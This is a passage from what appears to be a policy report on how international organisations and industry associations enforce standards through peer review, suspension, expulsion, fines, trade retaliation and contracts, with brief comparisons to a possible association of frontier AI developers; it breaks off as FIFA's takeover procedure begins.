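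Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American nuclear plants fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its rules over the same years and utilities earned more when their plants ran without interruption. INPO's evaluations also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

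### The world association and the limits of peer pressure

Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Like INPO, it sends teams of peers to review plants and keeps their reports confidential. It has brought foreign experts into plants in countries that would not admit a foreign regulator. But its members answer to dozens of national regulators and buy insurance from many insurers, so no single outsider can make an operator act on a bad review.

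For its first two decades, WANO gave plants no overall grade, and years could pass between reviews. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, it decided to review each plant every four years and to examine preparations for severe accidents more closely. Germany closed eight reactors within months of the accident, which showed that an accident at one plant can also harm operators in other countries. WANO's members therefore had a reason to care about one another's plants, but they lacked INPO's means of pressure.

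Banks everywhere act on FATF's ratings, but its members often have little to lose from one another's failures, and a lax financial centre can even win business from a strict one. FATF therefore has to publish its findings so that outsiders will enforce its standards. INPO, by contrast, can keep its grades private because the chief executives, the insurer and the regulator already have reasons to act on them. Both bodies need people to believe their ratings, so favouritism would hurt FATF, just as missing the damage at Davis-Besse hurt INPO.

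INPO had another advantage that is harder to copy. When it began, most American utilities were local monopolies, so they could admit weaknesses to each other without losing customers. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but recognised that oil companies compete directly and guard their technology. Frontier AI developers are closer to the oil companies, though public scorecards and insurance could supply some of the outside pressure. The commission also wanted the drilling institute kept apart from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, but in 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within that group.

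## Suspension, expulsion and exit

A body can take away the benefits of membership without waiting for banks or insurers to react to a finding. Suspension temporarily removes some or all of a member's rights, and expulsion ends its membership. Some members leave before the others can vote to expel them, and some threaten to leave so that the others will relax the rules.

### What a member can lose

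Membership of an organisation of states brings political recognition, a claim on shared resources and influence over other members' policies (Klabbers 2022, *Inclusion and Exclusion in International Organizations*). A body can remove these benefits separately. *Membership sanctions* (Buscemi 2025) describes measures ranging from a partial interruption of services, through the loss of particular rights, to expulsion. Associations of companies can also withdraw a certificate that customers or business partners look for.

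| What the body removes | Example | What the member keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Russia's delegation in the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, 2014 | Its seat among the governments, and its citizens' access to the human rights court |
| Funds and services | The Commonwealth's technical help to Fiji, 2009 | Help with restoring democracy |
| Participation | Russian teams in most international sport, 2022 | Membership of most of the federations |
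| Certification | An airline's place on a public safety register | Its licence to fly, which its government issues |
| Membership | Russia's place in the Council of Europe, 2022 | Liability for what it did as a member |

These measures hurt different people. Removing a government's votes hurts the government, withdrawing technical help may hurt its population, and banning teams mainly hurts athletes who had no part in the breach.

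### Why suspension usually comes first

A suspended member still has a reason to comply, because it can get its rights back, and it usually keeps its duties, such as paying dues or admitting inspectors. After an expulsion, the body has less to offer the former member and little authority over it. Suspension, like other mild penalties, is also easier for members to agree on. The UN Charter allows expulsion on the Security Council's recommendation, but the UN has never expelled a member.

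Many founding treaties don't mention suspension, and some bodies have excluded members without an explicit rule allowing it. *Outcasting the Aggressor* (Buscemi, 2022) examines whether organisations acted lawfully when they excluded Russia in this way after its invasion of Ukraine. Acting without such a rule may be quick, but it gives the excluded member a procedural complaint unrelated to its conduct.

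Most suspensions come with conditions for return. After a coup, the other members may ask for a timetable for elections, a transitional government or a revised constitution. They do not always insist on these conditions, and a government that expects them to relent can wait instead of complying. The Arab League suspended Syria in 2011 over its violent repression of protests and readmitted it in 2023 under the same president, without the reforms it had sought.

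### How often it happens, and whether conduct changes

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) draws on a dataset covering 534 organisations and 198 countries, which the two political scientists built from news reports, archives and other sources. Writing on the political science website Good Authority, they count 387 withdrawals from 1914 to 2022 and 101 suspensions from 1939 to 2022. They include expulsions among the suspensions because only a handful proved permanent. Worldwide, that averages three or four withdrawals and just over one suspension a year.

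Almost 70% of the suspensions followed coups, seriously flawed elections or large declines in democracy and human rights. Suspensions became more common from the late 1990s, peaked in 2013 and then declined. Nearly 80% of suspended states later returned, compared with half of those that withdrew. Their return is weak evidence of compliance because bodies sometimes readmit states that have changed little.

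Bodies also punish members unevenly. States with powerful regional allies, oil or large economies are significantly less likely to be suspended. Some organizations also suspend members more often than others. *Membership Suspension across Five Regional Organizations (1991–2014)* (Hardt and Sasley, 2018) lists repeated suspensions by the African Union after coups but none by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), although the army seized power in Thailand, a founding member, in 2006 and 2014.

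The effect of a suspension on conduct is difficult to measure because the coup that prompts it also frightens investors and damages democracy. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) tried to separate the effects of suspension from those of the coup in a preliminary draft, *The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding*, by controlling for coups, flawed elections, wars and declines in human rights. Between 1984 and 2017, suspension was associated with a fall of 2.7 points on a 100-point index of political risk, on which a lower score means more risk. The fall was concentrated in poorer states and in those between democracy and autocracy. Suspended states were also more likely to face sanctions afterwards. For example, three organisations suspended Guinea-Bissau in April 2012, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in May.

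Suspension had no detectable benefit for a country's level of democracy, the time until its next election or the intensity of civil war. Smaller effects may have gone undetected, since no worldwide data cover modest steps such as lifting a curfew or appointing a transitional government. Cases where a government backed down under the threat of suspension are also missing, because those governments were never suspended. Still, on this evidence, suspension is better at punishing a breach than at ending it.

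### The Commonwealth

The Commonwealth, an association mostly of former British colonies, has no procedure for expelling a member, but a small group of foreign ministers can suspend one from its councils. The group has suspended five countries, two of them more than once.

| Member | Suspended | How the suspension ended |
|---|---|---|
| Fiji | 1987–1997 | Readmission under a new constitution |
| Nigeria | 1995–1999 | An elected president took office |
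| Pakistan | 1999–2004 | Readmission with the coup leader still president and head of the army |
| Fiji | 2000–2001 | Elections |
| Zimbabwe | 2002–2003 | Zimbabwe left |
| Fiji | 2006–2014 | An election, which the coup leader won |
| Pakistan | 2007–2008 | Elections and a new government |
| Gabon | 2023–2025 | An election, which the coup leader won |

Nigeria looks like the clearest success, though the death of its military ruler, Sani Abacha, probably did more than isolation to bring back elected government. The Commonwealth suspended Nigeria after Abacha's government hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other activists. Abacha stayed in power until he died in 1998. His successor arranged elections, and Nigeria had an elected president four years after the suspension. Isolation may have encouraged the successor to hand over power.

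The Commonwealth excluded Fiji from its councils in 2006, then extended the exclusion in 2009 to all its meetings, technical help and the Commonwealth Games. Fiji did not hold an election until 2014. The Commonwealth only partially suspended Gabon and gave it two years to hold elections, which it did four months before the deadline. Gabon voted sooner under the milder measure, but its new rulers had announced a similar timetable themselves. Both countries held the election the Commonwealth had asked for, and in both the man who had seized power remained in office.

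Zimbabwe shows the risk of pressing a member that is ready to leave. When the other Commonwealth members extended its suspension over a violent and disputed election, President Robert Mugabe withdrew the country and stayed in power for another fourteen years.

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger did the same in West Africa. The regional bloc, ECOWAS, suspended all three after their armies seized power. They left in January 2025 and formed their own alliance, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see as an attempt to save face. Because they left together, each kept the other two as partners.

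### Russia and the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the European Union. People in its member states can take their own government to the Council's court in Strasbourg. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Council's parliamentary assembly took away the Russian delegation's votes. Russia boycotted the assembly and in 2017 stopped paying its dues, about 7% of the organisation's budget. The assembly restored the votes in 2019, although Russia still held Crimea. Many who supported this feared that Russia would otherwise leave and that Russians would lose access to the court.

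The Council of Europe acted faster after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 25 February 2022, the day after the attack, it suspended Russia's right to be represented in its main bodies, but Russians could still bring cases to the European Court of Human Rights. On 15 March, Russia gave notice that it was leaving, which would have taken effect at the end of the year. The Council expelled it the next day.

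The court has no jurisdiction over anything Russia did after 16 September 2022. At the end of 2021, Russia accounted for about a quarter of pending cases, more than any other country. The judges still rule on earlier events, but under laws Russia passed in June 2022, its officials must ignore new judgments. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think the departure benefited President Putin's government because Russian citizens could no longer bring new complaints against it.

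The other members covered the missing dues and no longer had to share decisions on human rights with a government waging a war of conquest, which is a reasonable defence of the expulsion. But the expulsion did not stop the war, and it deprived Russians of a protection that the suspension had left in place.

Greece's military government also withdrew from the Council before a vote, in December 1969, when suspension looked likely. Greece rejoined in 1974, after the regime collapsed.

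### Russia's exclusion from sport

The IOC accused Russia of breaking the Olympic Truce, a promise not to fight from a week before the Olympic Games until a week after the Paralympics. The UN General Assembly had endorsed the truce for the 2022 Winter Games in Beijing, and Russia invaded Ukraine before the truce ended. On 28 February the IOC recommended that sports federations keep out athletes from Russia and its ally Belarus.

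Some members had already gone further than their federations. FIFA first proposed that Russia's footballers play in neutral countries without their flag or anthem. Poland, Sweden and the Czech Republic, Russia's possible opponents in World Cup qualifying, refused to play them anywhere, and FIFA then suspended the Russian team. Their refusals had largely outcast the team before FIFA suspended it.

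The exclusion weakened over time. Federations began to admit individual Russians as neutrals, and 15 competed at the 2024 Paris Olympics, although most team bans remained. The IOC lifted its ban in July 2026, while Russia was still at war. The athletes could not end the invasion, and the government that could had far more at stake than medals. However, the ban kept the Russian flag off the podium for four years and spared Ukrainians and others from having to play Russian teams.

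### An audit as a condition of membership

Associations of companies can make passing a test a condition of membership. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) represents some 350 airlines, which carry more than 80% of the world's air traffic. It introduced a safety audit in 2003 and later required members to pass it. By 2009 every member had to be on the register of airlines that had passed, and those that missed the deadline lost their membership.

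Outside auditors check an airline's maintenance, cockpit procedures, training and other operations against hundreds of standards. The airline must correct any failures before it can join the public register, and must repeat the audit regularly, traditionally every two years. Airlines that sell seats on each other's flights often rely on the register instead of auditing every partner themselves, so an airline that fails may lose passengers as well as its membership. Rival airlines do not vote on the result, which makes it harder for them to push out a competitor on a pretext.

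IATA's figures for 2024 show 0.92 accidents per million flights for registered airlines and 1.70 for the rest. Some of this difference must come from which airlines pass the audit, since a company with modern aircraft and a strict national regulator will find it easier and would probably have fewer accidents even without it. But the audit also keeps badly run airlines from using IATA membership as a mark of safety. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had trouble preventing its members from doing the same.

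### Responsible Care before and after certification

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Four years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents, transport and other matters. But they assessed their own progress without outside auditors, and the association did not expel those that fell behind.

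Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed more than 3,000 American plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions data that companies must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size and industry. This let them test whether members' plants improved faster than non-members', even though the two groups made different products.

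Members improved more slowly than non-members, and heavy polluters were more likely to be members. King and Lenox concluded that, without explicit sanctions, companies could benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little to earn it. King and Lenox could not observe what the same members would have done outside the programme, and the codes cover more than emissions.

Later results were more mixed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme from 1988 to 2001. They estimated in one 2013 paper that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, and in another that it cut accidents by more than two-thirds. An explosion damages the company's own plant and stops production, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. Members may therefore have followed the codes that served their own interests and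 neglected the others.

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, changed the rules in the 2000s. Self-assessment is no longer enough to remain a member; outside auditors must certify a company's management systems, and the Council publishes results for individual companies. The certificate confirms that a company has procedures for setting goals and correcting problems, but it does not require a particular level of emissions, so a company with high emissions can pass. The industry's emissions were also falling for other reasons, so members' own progress figures cannot show how much of the decline was due to certification.

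### Exit as a counter-threat

Members can also gain leverage over an organisation by threatening to leave it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that, by some counts, states do not follow through on about 90% of their threats to withdraw. They see most exits as a bargaining tactic that states use when their preferences have diverged from other members' or when their power is declining and they expect less influence later. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail, because it thought the postal rates favoured senders in China. It obtained better terms and stayed.

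*Between Crisis and Revival* found that when regional organisations changed after a member threatened to leave, the change often strengthened them. Researchers disagree about whether stricter bodies lose more members. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link, but Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) found that organisations with more authority had more withdrawals.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had much less leverage over its members, because a bank outside it could still lend to anyone. It began in April 2021 with UN support and 43 banks, and grew to more than 140. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets. In return they gained some credibility with investors and campaigners, and received common guidance on how to measure progress.

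The alliance began making concessions before any large American bank left. In 2022 a UN-backed campaign called Race to Zero tightened the criteria that the alliance's members had to meet, and wanted them to phase out support for fossil fuels. That September the *Financial Times* reported that several American banks feared lawsuits and had threatened to quit. Race to Zero softened its wording, and in October the coalition to which the alliance belonged stopped requiring members to meet the campaign's criteria.

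Outside pressure continued in the same month, when 19 Republican state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks about their role in the alliance. Politicians in oil-producing states accused banks of boycotting the oil industry, and some argued that competitors who coordinated their climate policies were breaking competition law. All six banks left between 6 December 2024 and 7 January 2025, as Donald Trump prepared to return to office. Canada's largest banks followed within weeks, and several Japanese banks had left by the end of March.

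In April 2025 the alliance's remaining members voted to loosen its central commitment, so that banks could align their lending with limiting global warming to "well below" 2°C instead of 1.5°C. HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. Barclays said that with most global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's plans. The alliance suspended its activities in August and closed on 3 October 2025, leaving its guidance for banks to use as they wished.

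Looser rules could not solve the banks' main problem, because membership itself attracted investigations. Each departure also made membership less valuable to the remaining banks. Some of the banks kept their own climate targets after leaving, but other members could no longer hold them to those targets.

### When exclusion works

Exclusion deters a member only if membership is worth more to it than the breach, so it works best when the lost benefits are hard to find elsewhere. An airline, for example, would struggle to replace the partners and passengers it lost. A seat at a meeting matters far less to a government at war or a general who has just seized power.

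For the threat of expulsion to work, the other members must also be able to do without the offender. Suppose tolerating a breach would leave them 5 points a year worse off, because others would start to copy it. They would gain by expelling a small member whose participation is worth 1 point a year to them, but lose by expelling a large one whose participation is worth 8. The large member knows this, so the threat has little effect on it. This may help explain why economic power protects states from suspension.

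International organisations usually survive a member's departure. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, studied 532 organisations and found that withdrawals did not, on average, raise the risk of collapse. The exit of a founding member did raise the risk, as it could weaken an organisation's leadership and legitimacy. Organisations were more likely to survive when economically powerful states left, often because the organisation reformed or the state returned.

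An association of companies may not be as resilient. Most intergovernmental organisations require six months' to a year's notice of withdrawal, which leaves time to negotiate, but a bank could leave the alliance by issuing a press release. Several of the banks that left were founding members.

An association of frontier AI developers would be even less able to lose members. Exclusion could be a stronger penalty if insurers, large customers or governments required the association's certificate, much as airlines look for IATA's when they choose partners. The benefit of membership would then depend less on every large competitor staying in, and a developer that left would still need to pass the audit.

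## Fines, withheld money and trade retaliation

A body that needs to keep a member can try to penalize it financially without expelling it. Few bodies can collect a fine directly. Most rely on withholding money they already owe the member, on other members' tariffs, or on national courts.

| Penalty | Who sets the amount | How the member pays |
|---|---|---|
| EU court fine | The EU's Court of Justice | If the state doesn't pay, the European Commission deducts the fine from EU funds due to it |
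| EU budget freeze | National ministers, on the Commission's proposal | The EU withholds the money, and some of it eventually expires |
| WTO retaliation | Arbitrators, if the two sides disagree | The winning state raises tariffs on the loser's exports |
| Montreal Protocol trade ban | Nobody; it depends on the trade lost | Members refuse to trade with outsiders |
| Kyoto Protocol deduction | A rate fixed in advance | The state gets a smaller emissions allowance in the next period |
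| Bangladesh Accord arbitration | Arbitrators, or the parties in a settlement | The company pays, and national courts can force it to |

### Court fines in the European Union

The EU can fine companies under some of its laws, including the AI Act, and its highest court, the Court of Justice, can fine member governments. Fining a government usually takes two lawsuits. In the first, the Commission or another member state asks the Court to find that a state has broken EU law. A state that loses must comply without delay but normally pays nothing. If the Commission thinks the state has not complied, it can sue again and ask for a lump sum, a daily penalty that runs until the state complies, or both. In urgent cases the Court can order a state to stop the disputed conduct before the first case ends, and can add a daily penalty if the state ignores the order.

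In December 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union found that Hungary had restricted access to asylum, unlawfully detained applicants in "transit zones" and pushed migrants back across its border fence without legal safeguards. Hungary closed the transit zones but kept most of the other rules. On 13 June 2024 the Court ordered it to pay €200 million plus €1 million for each further day of delay. Of the daily sum, €900,000 was for the asylum rules and €100,000 for the removals, according to the Court's *Asylum policy* (2024).

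The Commission had asked for far less. Its proposed daily penalty was about €16,400, which it calculated by multiplying a standard €2,683 by 13 for seriousness (on a scale of 1 to 20), by 1 for duration (1 to 3) and by 0.47 for Hungary's economy and its weight in EU institutions. The Court treats such figures only as a point of reference. It considers how serious and how long the breach has been, what the state can afford, and how much pressure it would take to change the state's conduct. The judges concluded that Hungary was deliberately evading a whole common policy and shifting the costs onto other states. They set the daily penalty at 61 times the Commission's request and the lump sum at 191 times its request, according to law professor Gavin Barrett's *Introductory Note to Case C-123/22*.

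Hungary did not pay, so the Commission began deducting the fines from Hungary's EU funds. They had reached €930 million by June 2026, according to Népszava's *Több mint 300 milliárd forintba került eddig az Orbán-kormány riogatása a menekültekkel*. At €1 million a day, they would have reached about €1.1 billion by early December. Hungary's asylum rules stayed in force despite the deductions. A year of daily penalties comes to less than 0.2% of Hungary's annual output, and Viktor Orbán's government had built much of its political appeal on keeping migrants out.

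His successor, Péter Magyar, has kept the border policy since he took office in May 2026. He called the fine unfair and asked for the money back (Mediafax's *Premierul Ungariei cere UE să returneze amenzile pentru migrație și fondurile blocate*). A compromise may depend on two temporary laws that expire at the end of the year. One created a special regime for a migration "crisis", and the other makes people register their wish for asylum at a Hungarian embassy abroad. Experts doubted that letting these laws lapse would satisfy the Court (Euronews' *Expiring migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines*, 2026). On 2 December a member of parliament from Magyar's party said the fine could end soon, but the Commission still insisted on full compliance (Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines*, 2026).

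Poland changed its conduct a little more under a similar fine. In October 2021 the Court imposed a fine of €1 million a day because Poland had not suspended a disciplinary system that threatened judges' independence. Poland amended the law in June 2022, and the Court halved the fine in 2023. But Poland refused to pay, and the dispute ended only after a new government took over in 2023, according to European Newsroom. Poland also challenged €320.2 million of the Commission's deductions, arguing that the 2022 law had brought it into compliance (Eunews, 2025). It lost in February 2025.

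In another Polish case, the Court did not let a late settlement erase a fine. After the Czech Republic complained about the Turów coal mine near its border, the Court ordered Poland to stop digging in May 2021. Poland kept digging, and the Court imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day. The two countries settled in February 2022, but the Commission still deducted €68.5 million, or 137 days of fines, according to European Interest's *Court of Justice rules in favour of the Commission*. In January 2026 the Court confirmed that the settlement had not cancelled the penalties retroactively (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s appeal*, 2026). Otherwise, a state could have ignored the order for months and then avoided the fines by settling.

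### EU funds withheld over the rule of law

The EU has been able to withhold larger sums since 2021, when a new regulation allowed it to suspend payments to a state whose breaches of the rule of law put EU money at risk. The Commission proposes the suspension and national ministers approve it by a weighted majority, so one friendly government can't block it, although one can block the final finding under Article 7. In December 2022 ministers suspended about €6.3 billion in funding for Hungary, mainly because of corruption risks and flawed public procurement.

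Because Orbán's government had not made enough of the required reforms, more than €1 billion of the withheld money expired at the end of 2024 and again at the end of 2025. Hungary permanently lost about €2.1 billion, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Ungarn*.

The EU also froze other funds for Hungary under separate rules, but withholding money is a weaker threat when the body needs the member's vote on something else. In December 2023 the Commission released about €10 billion after Hungary reformed its courts, saying that Hungary had met the conditions. The next day, EU leaders opened membership talks with Ukraine while Orbán, who could have vetoed the decision, was out of the room. Gavin Barrett calls this effectively extortion, and the European Parliament sued the Commission over the release.

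Magyar campaigned on recovering the frozen money. In May 2026 the Commission agreed with him to release €16.4 billion, subject to 27 main conditions and more than 100 others, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*. His government gave Hungary's anti-corruption authority more power, tightened procurement rules and joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. On 13 October ministers lifted the 2022 suspension and made the remaining €4.2 billion available, as Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026) reports. Another €2 billion stayed blocked over asylum, academic freedom and a child-protection law.

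Orbán's government had made some changes to get money, but it preferred losing €2.1 billion to making the rest. The freeze may have helped to defeat him, since the economy was stagnating and his opponent, Magyar, promised to get the funds released, although voters were also angry about corruption itself. Once Magyar was in office, the conditions gave him a detailed list of reforms and a reason to make them quickly. He moved much faster on corruption, where he had promised change, than on asylum, where he agreed with much of Orbán's policy.

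### How the WTO sets the size of retaliation

The WTO has no budget payments to withhold, so the winner of a dispute must put pressure on the loser through trade. After a ruling, the losing state gets a "reasonable period" to comply, normally no more than 15 months. If it doesn't comply, the two sides may negotiate compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods. If that fails, the winner may ask permission to suspend some of its own trade commitments, usually by raising tariffs. The retaliation must be equivalent to the harm, and arbitrators decide the amount if the two sides disagree.

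Arbitrators estimate what the winning country would have exported if the losing country had complied, then subtract the winning country's actual exports. Suppose a country would have sold a million cattle at $1,000 each, but an illegal rule cut this to 800,000 at $900 each. Its export revenue falls from $1 billion to $720 million, so the harm is $280 million a year.

In 2008, Canada and Mexico complained about an American law that required shops to label meat with the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Meat companies had to keep foreign cattle and pigs separate to comply, so many bought fewer of them or paid less for them. Canada asked to retaliate by just over C$3 billion a year. On 7 December 2015, the arbitrators allowed C$1.05 billion a year, partly because they refused to count losses on animals that Canadian farmers had sold at home. They allowed Mexico $228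 million a year.

Canada planned tariffs of 100%, which would probably have stopped most of the trade they covered. It could therefore choose American goods with annual sales in Canada of about C$1.05 billion. Its list of possible targets ranged from pork to wine, which gave exporters in many American states a reason to complain to Congress. Congress repealed the labelling rules for beef and pork on 18 December, before any tariffs took effect.

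The threat worked quickly, but the case had taken seven years. Canadian farmers got nothing for their earlier losses because WTO awards cover only continuing harm. A government can therefore break a rule for some time with little penalty. The United States imposed tariffs on steel in March 2002, lost at the WTO in November 2003 and dropped them the next month, when the EU was about to retaliate. By then, the tariffs had protected American steelmakers for about 20 months.

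### Why a small state gains little from retaliating

Canada bought almost a fifth of American goods exports in 2015. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people, had no comparable leverage when it challenged American restrictions on foreign online gambling. It won on the main points in 2005 and asked to impose $3.44 billion a year in trade retaliation, more than twice the size of its economy, while the United States estimated the harm at $500,000.

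In 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million in retaliation. Most of them accepted that the United States could have complied by opening only its market for online bets on horse races, so they left other forms of gambling out of the calculation. The amount was about 0.001% of American exports that year, which exceeded $1.6 trillion.

Antigua relied on American goods, so tariffs would have raised prices for its own people without hurting American exporters. The arbitrators therefore let it suspend protection for American copyrights, patents and trademarks up to the same value. Selling American films without paying the studios might have hurt a politically influential industry, but it could also have frightened investors and angered Antigua's most powerful trading partner. Antigua obtained formal permission in 2013 but did not use it, and the United States kept its restrictions.

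Developing countries have proposed, as one remedy, letting several members retaliate for the same breach, and some have suggested letting a small state sell its right to retaliate to a larger one. WTO members have adopted neither idea. Countries that had suffered no harm would have to pay for enforcement through higher import prices, and large members have little reason to accept a rule that would strengthen the threat of retaliation against them.

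### Appeals without judges

Even a large state can now find it hard to reach the retaliation stage, because the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals against panel rulings, doesn't have enough judges. It needed three for each case, but the United States blocked new appointments, leaving only one from 11 December 2019. The United States complained that the judges had exceeded their powers and missed deadlines.

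The members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending. A state that loses can therefore keep the ruling from gaining legal force by appealing to a court that cannot hear the case. The state then faces no deadline for compliance and no authorised retaliation. In November 2022, for example, Indonesia lost a case about its ban on nickel ore exports. It appealed the next month and kept the ban.

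In 2020 the EU and some other members set up a temporary alternative to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body, in which arbitrators hear appeals. China and Japan have joined, but the United States and Indonesia have not. In 2021 the EU also gave itself the power to retaliate when an opponent blocks a case by appealing. This restores the threat of retaliation, but only for a market as large as the EU's, and without an independent ruling on the appeal. Panels still hear cases, and some governments settle or promise not to appeal. But a member that has not joined the alternative can usually avoid a binding ruling.

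### The ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders

The 1987 Montreal Protocol mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans. A country outside the treaty could have kept making CFCs cheaply and attracted manufacturers trying to escape the rules. The treaty therefore banned members from importing CFCs from non-members from 1990 and, by 1993, from exporting CFCs to them. Members also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it already met the treaty's limits.

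Countries that stayed out of the treaty lost more trade as others joined. Suppose a country has ten trading partners and would gain 30 points by staying out, but would lose 5 points in trade for each partner that is a member. If four partners are members, it would lose 20 points, so it stays out. If eight are members, it would lose 40, so it joins. In Scott Barrett's pollution model, by contrast, a country had more reason to stay out when a treaty had more members.

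The threat was also believable because members had little to lose by carrying it out. They were already reducing their use of CFCs, and a ban on imports protected their own manufacturers from competitors outside the treaty.

South Korea, which exported many refrigerators and cars with air conditioning, joined in 1992. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, but only after richer members had created a fund to pay for poorer countries to switch from CFCs. Poorer countries also had ten extra years to meet the limits. Cheaper substitutes for CFCs also made joining easier, so it is hard to say how much the trade ban achieved on its own. By 2009 every UN member state had ratified the Protocol, and members have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally set out to control.

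Trade limits and funding were also used together when a member fell behind. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members let it export the chemicals only to a few neighbouring states, and foreign donors paid to close its factories. Russian production ended in 2000.

### Kyoto's deferred penalty

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gases that rich countries could emit from 2008 to 2012. As a penalty, a country would lose 1.3 tonnes from its allowance in the next period for every tonne over its limit. It would also lose the right to sell allowances to other countries.

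But countries still had to negotiate their limits for the next period. An offender could demand an allowance 130 million tonnes larger, which would cancel the penalty, or refuse to accept a new limit. The treaty had no trade ban to deter refusal, and it let any country leave with a year's notice.

Canada had promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 the government announced that it was leaving the treaty, and environment minister Peter Kent said meeting the target would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, two weeks before the first period ended, so Canada never faced the penalty. Its government had opposed the target for years and might have left anyway, but the rules gave it no reason to stay. Japan and Russia remained in the treaty but refused limits for the second period, so there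 was nothing to deduct a penalty from.

### The Bangladesh Accord

Trade measures reach companies only through their governments. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed near Dhaka in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, clothing companies accepted enforcement by contract instead. Many brands already had voluntary codes for their suppliers. Auditors had visited at least two of the building's factories under one such code, but nobody had asked them to check whether the building was sound.

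Two global union federations, several Bangladeshi unions and eventually more than 200 brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, which initially ran for five years. Its enforcement had several steps:

1. Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published the results.
2. Each factory received a schedule of repairs, and the brands promised to make sure it could afford them.
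3. A factory that did not cooperate received warnings. If these failed, every signatory had to stop buying from it.
4. A committee with equal numbers from the unions and the brands heard complaints against signatories. Either side could take its decision to binding arbitration.

Under the third step, a factory in breach of the Accord lost the business of all the signatories at once, whereas a single brand that dropped an unsafe factory might only have handed a cheap supplier to a competitor. The signatories stopped doing business with more than 100 factories for such breaches. By 2018 factories had completed over 80% of the repairs required by the first inspections, though many finished long after the original deadlines.

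In 2016 the unions began arbitration in The Hague against two brands, alleging that they had not pressed suppliers hard enough to make repairs on time and had not helped suppliers pay for them. In September 2017 the arbitrators ruled that they could hear the claims, despite the brands' objections. One brand settled in December. The other agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 was for a union fund to support workers. The settlements kept the brands' names secret, and the arbitrators never ruled on whether either had broken its promises.

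The Accord was binding on these companies because the unions could enforce it. Under a voluntary code, a brand wrote the rules, paid the auditor and decided what to do with the report. The Accord let the unions bring claims against the brands, and the unions had no sales to lose by doing so. Courts in most countries will enforce arbitration awards under a 1958 treaty, so the unions did not depend on Bangladesh's courts or on a new treaty.

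A contract still binds only those who sign it. The brands signed after a disaster that had brought protesters to their shops, while Walmart and Gap chose a separate programme that gave unions no comparable right to arbitration. That programme also reported that its factories had completed most repairs, so arbitration can't explain all the progress. Both programmes had independent inspections and could cut a factory off from its customers.

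Bangladesh's authorities could also limit what the contract achieved. Factory owners and the government resented foreign inspectors, and a court case threatened to close the Accord's Dhaka office. In 2020 a new council took over the inspections, and the owners of the inspected factories shared control of it with the brands and unions. Under a new agreement in 2021, the brands' duties were still enforceable through arbitration.

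## Taking over a member's internal affairs

A fine or a suspension leaves a member's own leaders in charge, and they may prefer the penalty to changing course, as Viktor Orbán's government did. A few bodies can instead replace a member's leaders, supervise them or give them orders. These powers go much further than inspection. An embedded evaluator at an AI developer, for example, can observe the company but can't tell it what to do.

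### How FIFA replaces a federation's leaders

FIFA normally forbids outsiders to interfere in a national football federation. Each federation must choose its leaders by a democratic procedure, and FIFA doesn't recognise leaders who took office any other way. FIFA's statutes (2024) make one exception, which allows FIFA's own Council to remove a federation's executive "under exceptional circumstances", after consulting the continental confederation, and install a "normalisation committee" for a limited time.

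The statutes don't define exceptional circumstances, but FIFA's internal guidelines give examples. *Temporary Rule, Structural Impact* (van der Steen, 2026), a master's thesis whose author had access to the guidelines, reports that these include mass resignations, an inability to hold valid elections, and terms of office that expire with no successor. FIFA should first have tried mediation and technical help, and the federation's own rules must offer no solution. These tests aren't binding. In urgent cases, the seven-member Bureau of the Council, made up of FIFA's president and the six confederation presidents, can dismiss an elected leadership.

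The takeover then proceeds in four steps:

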